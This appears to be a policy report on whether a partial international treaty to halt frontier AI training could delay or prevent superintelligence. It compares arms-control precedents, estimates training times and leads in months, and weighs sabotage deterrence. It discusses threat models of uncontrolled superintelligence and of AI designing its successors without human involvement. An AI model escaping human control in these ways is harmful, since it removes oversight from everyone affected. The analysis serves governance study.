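China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a research network funded by the Dutch government, reports that governments once used export controls mainly to stop the spread of weapons, but over the past decade have also come to use them to keep an economic advantage over rival powers. The American chip controls do some of both. Chinese officials have good reason to focus on the second purpose, because American leaders often say they want to stay ahead.

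Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai make a similar complaint about American licensing of chip sales worldwide, arguing that it draws even small buyers into "a comprehensive U.S. regulatory network". The MIRI agreement would be even stricter, since it would track every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. But China would help run it, and American companies would have to obey it too.

| | Controls to win a race | Controls that end on joining |
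|---|---|---|
| How can the target end them? | It can't do so by limiting its AI | By accepting the treaty's limits and inspections |
| Does the country imposing them limit its own AI? | No | Yes, equally |
| What does the target gain by restraint? | It falls further behind | It regains access to chips and markets |
| What is its likely response? | Smuggling, retaliation and domestic production | Some of the same, with joining as an alternative |

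The United States has never offered to lift its controls if China joins a treaty. China's refusal to slow down under the existing controls is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to controls it could end by joining. Offering to lift the existing controls may even work better than threatening new ones, because the United States has little left to restrict and many restrictions it could lift.

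A treaty would also make that reward less dangerous, because the chips could go to declared data centers where inspectors checked that they ran only existing models. But China would keep the chips if the treaty collapsed.

Each government would want the other to go first. China's leaders would remember the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which the United States lifted sanctions in return for limits on uranium enrichment. In 2018 President Trump left the agreement and restored the sanctions, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Chinese leaders could reasonably ask for chips before they stopped training AI models.

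The two governments could reduce the risk by making the exchange in stages. The United States might deliver a batch of chips every three months, if inspectors had confirmed that both countries had kept to the halt since the previous one. If either side stopped cooperating, the other would have lost a few months' worth of chips or training.

A president would also need the legal power to make this offer. As of December 3, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). If those controls became law without an exception for treaty members, the president would have to ask Congress to change the law before promising China any chips.

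## How did earlier treaties fare without major powers?

Governments have started several important treaties without one or more of the most powerful countries. Members have mostly kept their promises, but the behavior of countries outside the treaties has varied much more. Some slowly adopted the main rule without joining, and others joined once the terms suited them.

### The Partial Test Ban

France already had nuclear weapons in 1963 and refused to give up atmospheric tests. *The first nuclear test ban treaty* (Physics Today, 2009) notes that China also refused, just over a year before its first nuclear explosion. Both governments thought the existing nuclear powers, which had just finished their own largest tests, were trying to keep others from catching up. France conducted 46 atmospheric tests over Polynesia between 1966 and 1974, and China conducted 22 atmospheric tests between 1964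 and 1980.

The members' restraint was still very useful. According to the UN's scientific committee on radiation, French and Chinese tests accounted for only about 31 of the roughly 440 megatons released by all atmospheric tests. Radioactive carbon in the air reached roughly double its natural level around the time of the treaty, then fell even while France and China were testing.

Pressure from Australia and New Zealand led France to change how it tested nuclear weapons. Both countries sued France at the International Court of Justice in 1973, and New Zealand sent a warship with a cabinet minister aboard to the test zone. The court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries, but France rejected the court's authority and tested again that summer. In 1974 France promised to move its tests underground, and the court ruled that the promise was binding.

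China's last atmospheric test was in October 1980, and in 1986 it announced that it would hold no more. Neither country has signed the treaty, though both now abide by it, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

The treaty probably helped end French and Chinese atmospheric testing by making it look abnormal. But both countries had also learned to test underground, so they could stop atmospheric tests without giving up their weapons programs. Even so, France took 11 years to stop and China took 17.

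### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

France told the UN in 1968 that it would not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty but would behave exactly like the countries that did. It did not fully do so in the 1970s, when it agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants for extracting plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Both deals collapsed after American pressure.

China, which denounced the treaty as unfair to countries without nuclear weapons, did more damage by helping Pakistan become a nuclear power. In the early 1980s, while still outside the treaty, it reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons. Pakistan tested its own bombs in 1998 and still has its arsenal, long after China joined the treaty.

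France and China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 without any change to its terms. The treaty already recognized any country that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, so both could keep their weapons. By then the Cold War was over, and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in 1991 had made the spread of nuclear weapons look more dangerous. China also wanted to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

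China's exports did not change immediately after it joined. A Chinese company sold Pakistan magnets for uranium centrifuges around 1995, and in 1996 China promised not to help nuclear facilities that international inspectors could not visit. In 2004 it joined the main group of countries that coordinate their nuclear export rules. Membership seems to have given other governments a way to press China on particular sales.

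### The Mine Ban Convention

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 prohibits antipersonnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas have never joined. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines has tracked members and non-members since 1999, so the convention is probably the best-documented case of a weapons ban without the great powers.

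| Measure | Around the start | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Countries bound by the ban | 122 signed in December 1997 | 162 in November 2026 |
| Countries that produce mines or reserve the right to | More than 50 had produced them | 12, of which 4 appear active |
| Mines held by non-parties | About 160 million | Perhaps under 50 million |
| Confirmed transfers between governments | None from 1999 until late 2024 | Two announced by the United States |

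The first row's latest figure comes from *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), by the mine-clearance charity MAG. The others come from *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual report of the ICBL-CMC campaign. The figures are weaker evidence that countries outside the treaty followed the ban than they first appear.

Stockpiles are the clearest example. The campaign once estimated that China had 110 million mines. In 2014 China told the campaign it had fewer than five million, but nobody knows how it counted mines packed together in a single container. This revision accounts for about 105 million of the apparent fall of 110 million in stockpiles. China may have destroyed many mines, but the original estimate may also have been much too high. The record is firmer for members, which have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

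Most of the countries that stopped production also joined. Of about 40, only Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States stayed outside.

Landmine exports are better evidence of an effect on countries outside the Mine Ban Treaty. At least nine of them, including China, India, Russia and the United States, have announced formal halts to exports. ICBL-CMC credit both the campaign against mines and the treaty's stigma. The campaign's influence must have come first, though, because the American halt began in 1992, five years before the 1997 treaty.

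### Did American restraint last?

The United States followed most of the Mine Ban Treaty's rules for more than 20 years without joining it. It last used antipersonnel mines in the 1991 Gulf War, apart from a single munition in 2002, and last produced them in 1997. In 2014, the Obama administration banned production and promised to look for ways to join eventually, Just Security reported.

This restraint depended on who was president. The Stimson Center counts seven American landmine policies since 1996. The first Trump administration allowed production and use again in January 2020. The Biden administration limited use to the Korean Peninsula in 2022, but sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024.

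On December 2, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo reversing Biden's limits on land mines, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. He called mines a "force multiplier" and asked for a new policy that would allow their use anywhere in the world.

Other countries outside the mine ban have used mines when fighting. Myanmar's army has laid them every year since monitoring began, and Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since February 2022. Countries outside the ban seem to have respected it mainly when they did not think they needed mines.

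Casualty figures are a poor test of whether governments still follow the rules. Mines and unexploded weapons killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, according to the Associated Press's *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Syria had 1,602 of these casualties, largely because people were returning to areas where the war had left explosives.

### Why did five European countries leave?

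No country had left the Mine Ban Convention before 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 and left on December 27. Finland followed on January 10, 2026, and Poland on February 20. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five border Russia and cited its invasion of Ukraine.

It was not obvious that these countries needed to leave the Ottawa mine ban treaty for military reasons. Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving in January 2024, and their commander said that other weapons were far more effective. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without withdrawing. Three months later, the defense ministers of Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal. The politics had probably changed more than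 the military case by then.

The five countries that left the mine ban treaty had followed its rules for years, supported it at the UN and condemned Russia's mines in Ukraine. They left because of the behavior of Russia, which is not a member. Poland and Finland now plan to make millions of mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026).

Under the convention, a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing country is in an armed conflict, so Ukraine could not legally leave. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the convention, which the text does not allow. The withdrawal clause kept Ukraine formally a member, but there are growing signs that Ukrainian forces use mines.

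### The Convention on Cluster Munitions

Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. The 2008 convention banning them has 112 parties, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined.

Mines Action Canada reports no confirmed case of a country using, producing or transferring cluster munitions after joining the treaty. By the end of 2023, members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million small bombs, according to a news release that Public (2024) distributed.

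Countries that have not joined the treaty have changed much less. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as having used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Eighteen non-parties make these weapons, can still make them, or have not promised to stop.

For a time the stigma against cluster munitions seemed to reach American industry. Textron, their last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them. But the United States kept its stockpile and announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) reports that Israel will also make cluster munitions for the United States under a three-year contract from September 2025.

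In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. At least 47 countries criticized the decision, but less than four months later Lithuania gave notice that it was also leaving the mine convention. Criticism from other members evidently mattered less to it than the threat from Russia.

### The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

In July 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty that bans the possession of nuclear weapons. It took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 countries have joined. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations, and none has joined. The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it".

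No nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and China's arsenal has grown considerably since then. The treaty has also changed little for its members, which had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. However, the 2017 treaty also forbids them to host other countries' nuclear weapons or help with them, which might matter if an American ally joined.

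Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty hope that stigma will work slowly, as they think it did for landmines. In October 2020 the American government wrote to members and urged them to withdraw, a small sign in the supporters' favor because it suggests Washington did not think the treaty was entirely harmless. But an army can replace landmines with other weapons, whereas nuclear-armed governments think nothing else would protect them as well.

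### How much did Kyoto reduce emissions?

The Kyoto Protocol took effect without the United States. Australia stayed out at first, then ratified in December 2007 after a change of government. Canada withdrew in 2011, when its emissions were far above its target.

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 of the remaining members that took part fully in the first period, from 2008 to 2012, met their targets. But nine of them emitted more than their limits and covered the difference with credits from elsewhere, and many of the former communist countries, like Russia, had targets that were very easy to meet.

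Researchers have tried to estimate what members would have emitted without it.

| Study | Effect on members' own emissions | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) | About 7% lower | No fall in emissions from what members consumed |
| Almer and Winkler (2017) | Little evidence of any effect among major emitters | |
| Maamoun (2019) | About 7% lower | |

Countries already planning to cut emissions were more likely to ratify, which makes the effect of ratification hard to isolate. In the first study, Aichele and Felbermayr addressed this by using membership in the International Criminal Court to predict ratification. Countries that readily join treaties tend to join both, but the court has no obvious direct effect on emissions. The same governments may also have had greener voters, however, which would make the method less reliable.

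The study also found that Kyoto members imported more goods whose production caused emissions elsewhere, so some of the emissions they cut may have moved abroad. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, Kyoto had no trade restrictions on non-parties to discourage this.

Global carbon dioxide emissions rose by more than 40% between 1997, when the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, and 2012. The protocol would have required the United States to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7% below their 1990 level, but the country never ratified it, and its emissions in 2012 were about 5% above the 1990 level. China left a larger gap. It was a party to the protocol but had no emissions target, and its emissions nearly tripled over the same years.

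Governments later changed the terms in the Paris Agreement, letting each country choose its own targets. This made it possible for both the United States and China to join, but the United States still withdrew.

### How did the Law of the Sea change to attract industrial states?

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention covers shipping, fishing and coastal waters, but the dispute was about mining the deep seabed. The original text created an international authority with its own mining company. Private firms would have had to sell that company their technology on request, and the authority would have limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. Three-quarters of the members could eventually have changed the mining rules for all members.

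President Reagan refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and Britain and West Germany did not sign either. Other industrial countries signed but did not ratify. In November 1993 the convention received its 60th ratification, enough to bring it into force a year later, but almost all the ratifications had come from developing countries. Those countries faced having an expensive seabed mining authority without the states most able to pay for it or to mine.

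In July 1994 governments therefore adopted a second agreement that largely rewrote the seabed rules. It dropped the production limits and the compulsory sales of technology, and it let small groups of states with similar interests block decisions. It also reserved a council seat for the world's largest economy, which meant the United States.

Germany joined that October. France, China and Japan followed in 1996, and Russia and Britain in 1997. Most of these governments had held back for 12 years and then joined within three years of the change, so they very likely joined because of the new terms.

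The United States has not joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, even though its seabed mining rules were revised in 1994 to address American objections. President Clinton sent the revised treaty to the Senate that year, and the Foreign Relations Committee approved it in 2004 and again in 2007, but the full Senate never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators announced that they would oppose it, the minimum needed to deny it the required two-thirds majority.

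The United States nevertheless follows most of the convention. Reagan announced in 1983 that it would respect the rules on navigation and coastal waters, which suited its navy. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters, bypassing the convention's seabed authority. China is a party to the convention and has objected to the order, but it rejected a 2016 ruling under the convention that went against its claims in the South China Sea.

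### Comparing the seven treaties

| Treaty | Was members' restraint useful while outsiders continued? | Did outsiders adopt the main rule? | Did governments change terms to bring powers in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | Yes | Yes, after 11 and 17 years | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | France partly, China later | No, the original terms favored them |
| Mine Ban Convention | Yes | Partly, mostly in peacetime | No |
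| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Yes | Very little | Not for the main outsiders |
| Nuclear weapons prohibition | Little so far | No | No |
| Kyoto Protocol | Somewhat | No | Yes, through the Paris Agreement |
| Law of the Sea | Yes | Mostly, except on seabed mining | Yes |

**Restraint by members** helped most when each act they gave up would have done its own harm. Each atmospheric test they didn't conduct meant less fallout, and a field without mines was safe to farm whatever Russia did elsewhere. Kyoto's benefit was less secure because production could move to other countries. China's help to Pakistan shows a different weakness, since a single transfer caused harm that the members could not reverse.

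Stigma had the most effect on countries outside a treaty when they had little to lose by complying. Adam Bower's *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017) argues, with landmines as a main case, that treaties can create new standards of behavior even when the strongest states refuse to join. The decades of American restraint support this argument. The reversals since 2024 suggest that the standard was weaker than it looked, because countries had rarely had a pressing military need to break it.

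Changing the terms of the law of the sea convention in 1994 brought in most industrial countries but not the United States. By contrast, the mine ban negotiators refused to change their terms in September 1997, when the Clinton administration asked for an exception for Korea and a delay of several years. This kept the rule clear but left the country with the most powerful army outside the treaty. The cluster munitions negotiators compromised by letting members fight alongside non-members, which made it easier for American allies to join.

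### Do treaties change behavior or just attract the well-behaved?

A treaty can look very effective without changing anything. In a hypothetical world of 100 countries, 80 do not want a certain weapon and 20 do. The 80 sign a ban, and half of the other 20 build the weapon. No members have the weapon and 50% of non-members do, even though the ban stopped nobody from building it. Researchers call this effect selection, and it affects every comparison between members and non-members.

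Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments mostly comply with treaties because most treaties require little more than what governments would have done anyway. The cluster munitions convention's excellent compliance record may partly reflect this, since many of its members never had such weapons or had no plans to use them.

The political scientist Jana von Stein examined the problem in 2005 using an agreement on currency restrictions. Earlier research by Beth Simmons had found that signing the agreement changed governments' behavior, but von Stein found that most of this effect disappeared once she accounted for the kind of country that signed. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied with a method that compared similar countries and still found a substantial effect. The estimated effect of signing evidently depends a good deal on the statistical method.

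The most relevant study on weapons is by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016), who examined the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1970 to 2000. They found that countries that had ratified it were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after adjusting for each government's estimated willingness to join treaties in general. This is fairly good evidence that the treaty restrained some of its members, though no statistical method can fully measure a government's secret intentions. It does not show that the treaty restrained countries outside it.

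In 2022, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties on subjects from human rights to trade. They concluded that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, with trade and finance as the main exceptions. Enforcement was the only design feature they linked to better results. Their review mixes very different treaties and methods, so it is a weak guide to any particular treaty. But it gives little support to the idea that a norm alone would stop governments from doing something they value highly.

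### Which features carry over to a treaty that one outsider could defeat?

If Brazil, Canada and Germany joined a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, most of them would probably comply, as members of earlier bans have. But the benefit would be much less certain than with earlier bans, because a single non-member could cancel it by building superintelligence.

Stigma would put less pressure on the leading powers over AI than over earlier weapons. Reporters can photograph a minefield and monitoring stations can detect fallout, but a training run leaves little for the public to see. The United States also treats its lead in AI as a vital interest, whereas landmines were a minor weapon for its military. Stigma might have more effect on companies, as it may have had on Textron, because AI developers depend on investors and on engineers who can choose where to work. But a government that badly wanted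 the work done could look for another supplier, as the United States did with cluster munitions.

AI development could also move abroad, as production did under the Kyoto Protocol. AI developers can rent chips in other countries and relocate staff much more easily than a steel company can move a mill. If some countries stay outside a ban, it could push some of the most determined researchers to move there.

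The most useful precedent is the 1994 revision of the Law of the Sea. Governments changed the voting rules, the payments and the duty to share technology, but kept an international authority over the seabed. Drafters of a superintelligence treaty could bargain over similar terms, such as council votes, funding and access to existing models. They could not exempt the United States or China from the training limit in the way the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempted the nuclear powers from its ban on nuclear weapons.

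The European withdrawals are also a precedent for an AI treaty, and the more worrying one. Finland and Poland left a treaty on a fairly minor weapon because they feared one neighbor that had not joined. A member of an AI treaty would have a stronger reason to leave if it saw an outsider approaching superintelligence, and others might soon follow.

Finally, outsiders were slow to change. France took 11 years to stop its atmospheric tests, the industrial countries waited 12 years for better seabed rules, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had been in force for 22 years when France and China joined. Those delays were tolerable because the treaties could do some good in the meantime and the outsiders' actions did not end the world. Members of a superintelligence treaty could wait that long only if they had a way to slow the outsiders down.

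## Could a partial treaty prevent superintelligence if a leading power stayed out?

If the United States or China stayed out, a treaty could delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it, because companies in that country could keep training stronger models. The delay would depend on which countries joined.

| Inside the treaty | Who could still build superintelligence | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
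| Neither power | American companies, then Chinese ones | Almost none, unless an early chip embargo held |
| The United States only | Chinese companies | About seven months, or up to a few years if Chinese progress depends heavily on American technology |
| China only | American companies | Almost none, unless the United States chose to slow down |
| Both powers | Developers elsewhere and secret projects | Perhaps two years without enforcement, and possibly much longer with it |

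### How far behind is the next developer?

In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would gain around six months, and that a joint pause without enforcement elsewhere would gain a couple of years.

The first estimate has held up well. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

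Other figures suggest that the gap is closing. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous 12 months. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3%.

A gap in test scores is hard to convert into a lead in months. If an American model scores 98 out of 100 on a test and a Chinese one scores 95, the remaining questions may be the hardest, and the Chinese company could need anything from weeks to a year to build a model that answers them.

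The choice of tests matters too. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published results on 35 tests for its new model, Kimi K3. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to a count by the blogger scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Six to nine months still looks like a reasonable estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones.

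### What if the follower slows down too?

Today's gap between American and Chinese models only partly shows what would happen if the leader stopped. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap to estimate is the one that would exist if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese companies can do with their own chips, staff and data from what those companies get from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models.

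The difference could matter a great deal. Suppose superintelligence is *D* months of progress away at the leader's present pace. The follower is *g* months behind and moves at a fraction *s* of that pace. It will need (*g* + *D*)/*s* months to get there, so if the leader stops, the delay is

(*g* + *D*)/*s* − *D*.

Nobody knows *D*. The table sets it at 24 months purely as an illustration.

| Follower's speed | Delay if it starts 7 months behind | Delay if it starts 18 months behind |
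|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 7 months | 18 months |
| Three-quarters | 17 months | 32 months |
| Half | 38 months | 60 months |
| A quarter | 100 months | 144 months |

The six-month estimate effectively assumes that China would continue at the American pace on its own. If China managed only half that pace, an American halt would delay superintelligence by 38 months. That delay would fall to 26 months if superintelligence were closer, with *D* at 12 months. The formula also assumes a steady pace, which is doubtful if AI takes over more of the research.

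Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short to solve the alignment problem.

### Both powers outside

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI. Mistral, the leading French developer, was roughly 18 months behind in February 2026. If only middle powers stopped training, the leading developers would continue, so the direct delay to superintelligence would be close to zero.

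The members could still try to slow the two powers by withholding chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in frontier training runs was growing four to five times a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, this makes training 12 to 15 times more effective each year. If training runs stopped growing, better algorithms alone would still make training three times more effective each year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 41–44% of the earlier pace (log 3 divided by log 15 or log 12), so progress that would have taken 24 months would take four and a half to five years.

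An embargo would take a while to have this effect, because American companies could enlarge their training runs by giving each one a bigger share of the chips they already own. A million H100s would be less than a tenth of the compute in the United States. Running at 40% of full speed, they could perform 10^27 operations in about a month, which is 1,000 times the limit in the drafts.

### Only the United States inside

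If China stayed out of the treaty, Chinese companies could continue developing AI with the hardware they already have. Two hundred thousand H100-equivalents, a tenth of China's estimated total, could perform 10^27 operations in about five months.

Distillation would help Chinese companies at first, since they could keep learning from existing American models. It would help much less once they caught up and had no stronger model to copy. A Chinese company might therefore reach today's American level quickly and then slow down. If it stole the weights of the best American model, it would close the gap at once, so the United States would need very good security at its laboratories even during a halt.

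The MIRI agreement's exit rule would also work badly if China stayed out, because the 12 months' notice it requires is longer than the average American lead over China. If American leaders gave notice on the first day of the halt and China kept up its pace, China would be about five months ahead by the time American companies could legally resume. The companies would also have lost their chips. The Senate would have good reason to insist on a faster exit.

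### Only China inside

The leading companies would be free to continue, so China's restraint would not by itself delay the first superintelligence. But it would give the United States more room to slow down, because the nearest foreign developer outside the treaty would be about 18 months behind instead of seven.

An American president could use those extra 11 months for safety work without falling behind. Nothing would oblige the president to do so, and American companies would still race each other. China would have little reason to accept this arrangement unless its leaders feared an accident in their own laboratories or received something valuable in return.

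The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so a halt in China would have the indirect benefit of cutting off developers elsewhere from their main source of free, near-frontier models.

### Both inside, others outside

Only a treaty that included both the United States and China would legally bar every frontier developer from continuing. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that other countries have about 18% of the world's AI compute, or roughly three million H100-equivalents. American cloud companies own some of this compute and would presumably have to follow the treaty abroad.

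Mistral's position in early 2026 fits the estimate of a couple of years fairly well. But a country outside the treaty could start from an open-weight model instead of one of its own. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, and they can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded them. Members could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train such a model further, but an outsider could, and 1,000 H100s would reach that limit in about three days.

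The outsider's speed would therefore matter more than its starting point. By the formula above, if the outsider starts four months behind and moves at the leader's old pace, the treaty delays superintelligence by four months. At a quarter of that pace, the delay is more than seven years. Members' ability to slow an outsider that much depends mostly on chips, algorithms and people.

### How long would a banned training run take?

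The time for a training run is the number of operations divided by the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed the developer actually achieves. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in a common 16-bit number format, and 40% is a realistic share. For 1,000 chips and the drafts' limit of 10^24 FLOP, this gives

10^24 / (1,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds,

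or about 29 days. Sixteen chips, the most that the drafts would leave unmonitored, would need about five years.

The third column below shows how long it would take to reach the same capability after three years of better algorithms, if the compute needed keeps falling threefold a year and is therefore 27 times smaller by then. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how easily governments could find a data center of that size.

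| H100s | Time now | Time after three years | Could governments find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 10 weeks | Very hard |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 26 hours | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 2.6 hours | Probably |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 16 minutes | Easily |

These figures assume that the chips run without interruption and have fast connections between them. Scher and colleagues make a less cautious estimate for the smallest cluster. Using a simpler 8-bit format and half of full speed, they calculate that 16 chips would need two years, falling to under four weeks after three years.

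A training run of 10^24 FLOP would not produce a superintelligence with today's methods, since companies have trained models with far more. But the safe limit keeps dropping. To give the same protection after three years, members would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one, so inspectors would have to look for single chips. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and that governments probably could not, and should not, monitor them.

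Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, on its own cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about sevenfold, which equals roughly two years of normal progress.

The MIRI agreement's limits on research would not bind a country that stayed out. If the United States did not join and American laboratories published their methods, members would have to keep tightening their own limits, even if every other country obeyed the treaty.

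### Why does MIRI think incomplete membership can be enough?

MIRI argues that the agreement could still work without every country if its members control the chips. Members would also have to stop their citizens and companies from funding, teaching or joining banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved abroad to continue it could face arrest, while those who stopped could get paid jobs in safer fields.

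The rule on researchers could matter as much as the one on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, and note a common belief that frontier development depends on a few hundred of them. If 50 of those few hundred moved to a country outside the treaty, they could share a great deal of knowledge there.

MIRI is frank about what outsiders could do:

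- **Build superintelligence themselves,** which would cancel everyone else's caution.
- **Improve chips and algorithms,** so that smaller clusters became dangerous.
- **Hire researchers** who wanted to continue banned work.
- **Host secret projects** for member governments that wanted to cheat.
- **Undercut companies in member countries,** which would then lobby their governments to leave or stay out.
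- **Raise the cost of monitoring,** which would discourage small countries from joining.
- **Sprint for the finish,** which could lead members to abandon the treaty and race too.

Most of these problems would be manageable if the countries outside the treaty were small and had few chips. But MIRI's argument depends on both the United States and China being members, so it gives little support to a treaty that lacks either.

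### Could members stop an outsider by force?

The MIRI agreement lets members take "protective actions" as a last resort. If a member had credible evidence that any country was building superintelligence, or was about to, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb a data center. Except in an emergency, the member would first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it could not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government.

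Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review each action, though the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues point to three precedents. American and British forces bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli project, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Stuxnet also seems to have delayed Iran's nuclear program without ending it, since the bombing came 15 years later.

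Governments have been more careful with stronger countries. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program and raised the idea with the Soviet Union. They decided against an attack, although China had not yet tested a bomb.

### Would rivals sabotage each other without a treaty?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI before it could succeed. If each side expected this, neither would dare to try. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction.

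Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think sabotage of AI projects could be the default outcome. They describe it escalating from cyberattacks and secret tampering with models to the destruction of data centers or chip factories. If sabotage worked, it could restrain a power that had refused every treaty.

Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, doubts that it would. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, makes several objections:

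- Neither country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.
- Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.
- A country that reached superintelligence before the attack came could prevent it.
- Each side would watch the other so nervously that a mistake could start a war.

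He proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and spend more on protecting their societies from AI accidents and misuse. His proposal relies on his view that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment will give one country total power.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the danger of war comes from the race and would exist even without their proposal. They also think sabotage is practical, because the largest data centers are too big and hot to hide underground easily and most laboratories have weak security. Sabotage would only have to delay superintelligence for some years, until governments could verify an agreement. They suggest one clear trigger for sabotage, which is AI that designs its successors with no human involvement.

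A rival could struggle to tell when a laboratory had reached that trigger, because AI already helps with research and the shift to full autonomy may be gradual. The rival may also have too little time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years between full autonomy and superintelligence, but they acknowledge that David Abecassis, one of the MIRI agreement's drafters, thinks it could take only days or weeks. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that deterrence requires a level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time.

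### Is force credible against a nuclear power?

Cyber sabotage is a credible threat even against the United States or China, because governments hack each other regularly, the attacker can deny it, and a nuclear response to a spoiled training run would be far out of proportion. But its effects are probably temporary, since a company can repair its systems and restart training from a saved copy.

A threat of air strikes on the United States or China is much harder to believe. A president would have to risk nuclear war to stop a project that might fail anyway, and if the target country's leader thought the project was safe, they would see the attack as unprovoked. The threat becomes more believable if the attacker is convinced that the alternative is extinction, but by then the outsider might have almost finished building superintelligence.

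A treaty could make the trigger clearer by setting a numerical limit and sending inspectors. But a power that stayed out would have accepted neither, and its companies would already be over the limit in the draft treaties.

The threat of force is therefore most credible when the United States and China have both joined the treaty and the country outside it is weak. Force would be less reliable against a nuclear-armed outsider such as Russia or North Korea, though the two superpowers together could at least cut off its chip supply and hack its data centers. The threat is least credible when the outsider is the United States or China, even though a partial treaty would most need it in that case.

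### What could a partial treaty still achieve?

A treaty that could not stop the leading powers might still make a later agreement with them easier, most clearly by advancing work on verification. Most verification methods still need years of research, and Scher and Thiergart say effective verification could help bring about an agreement, as it has before.

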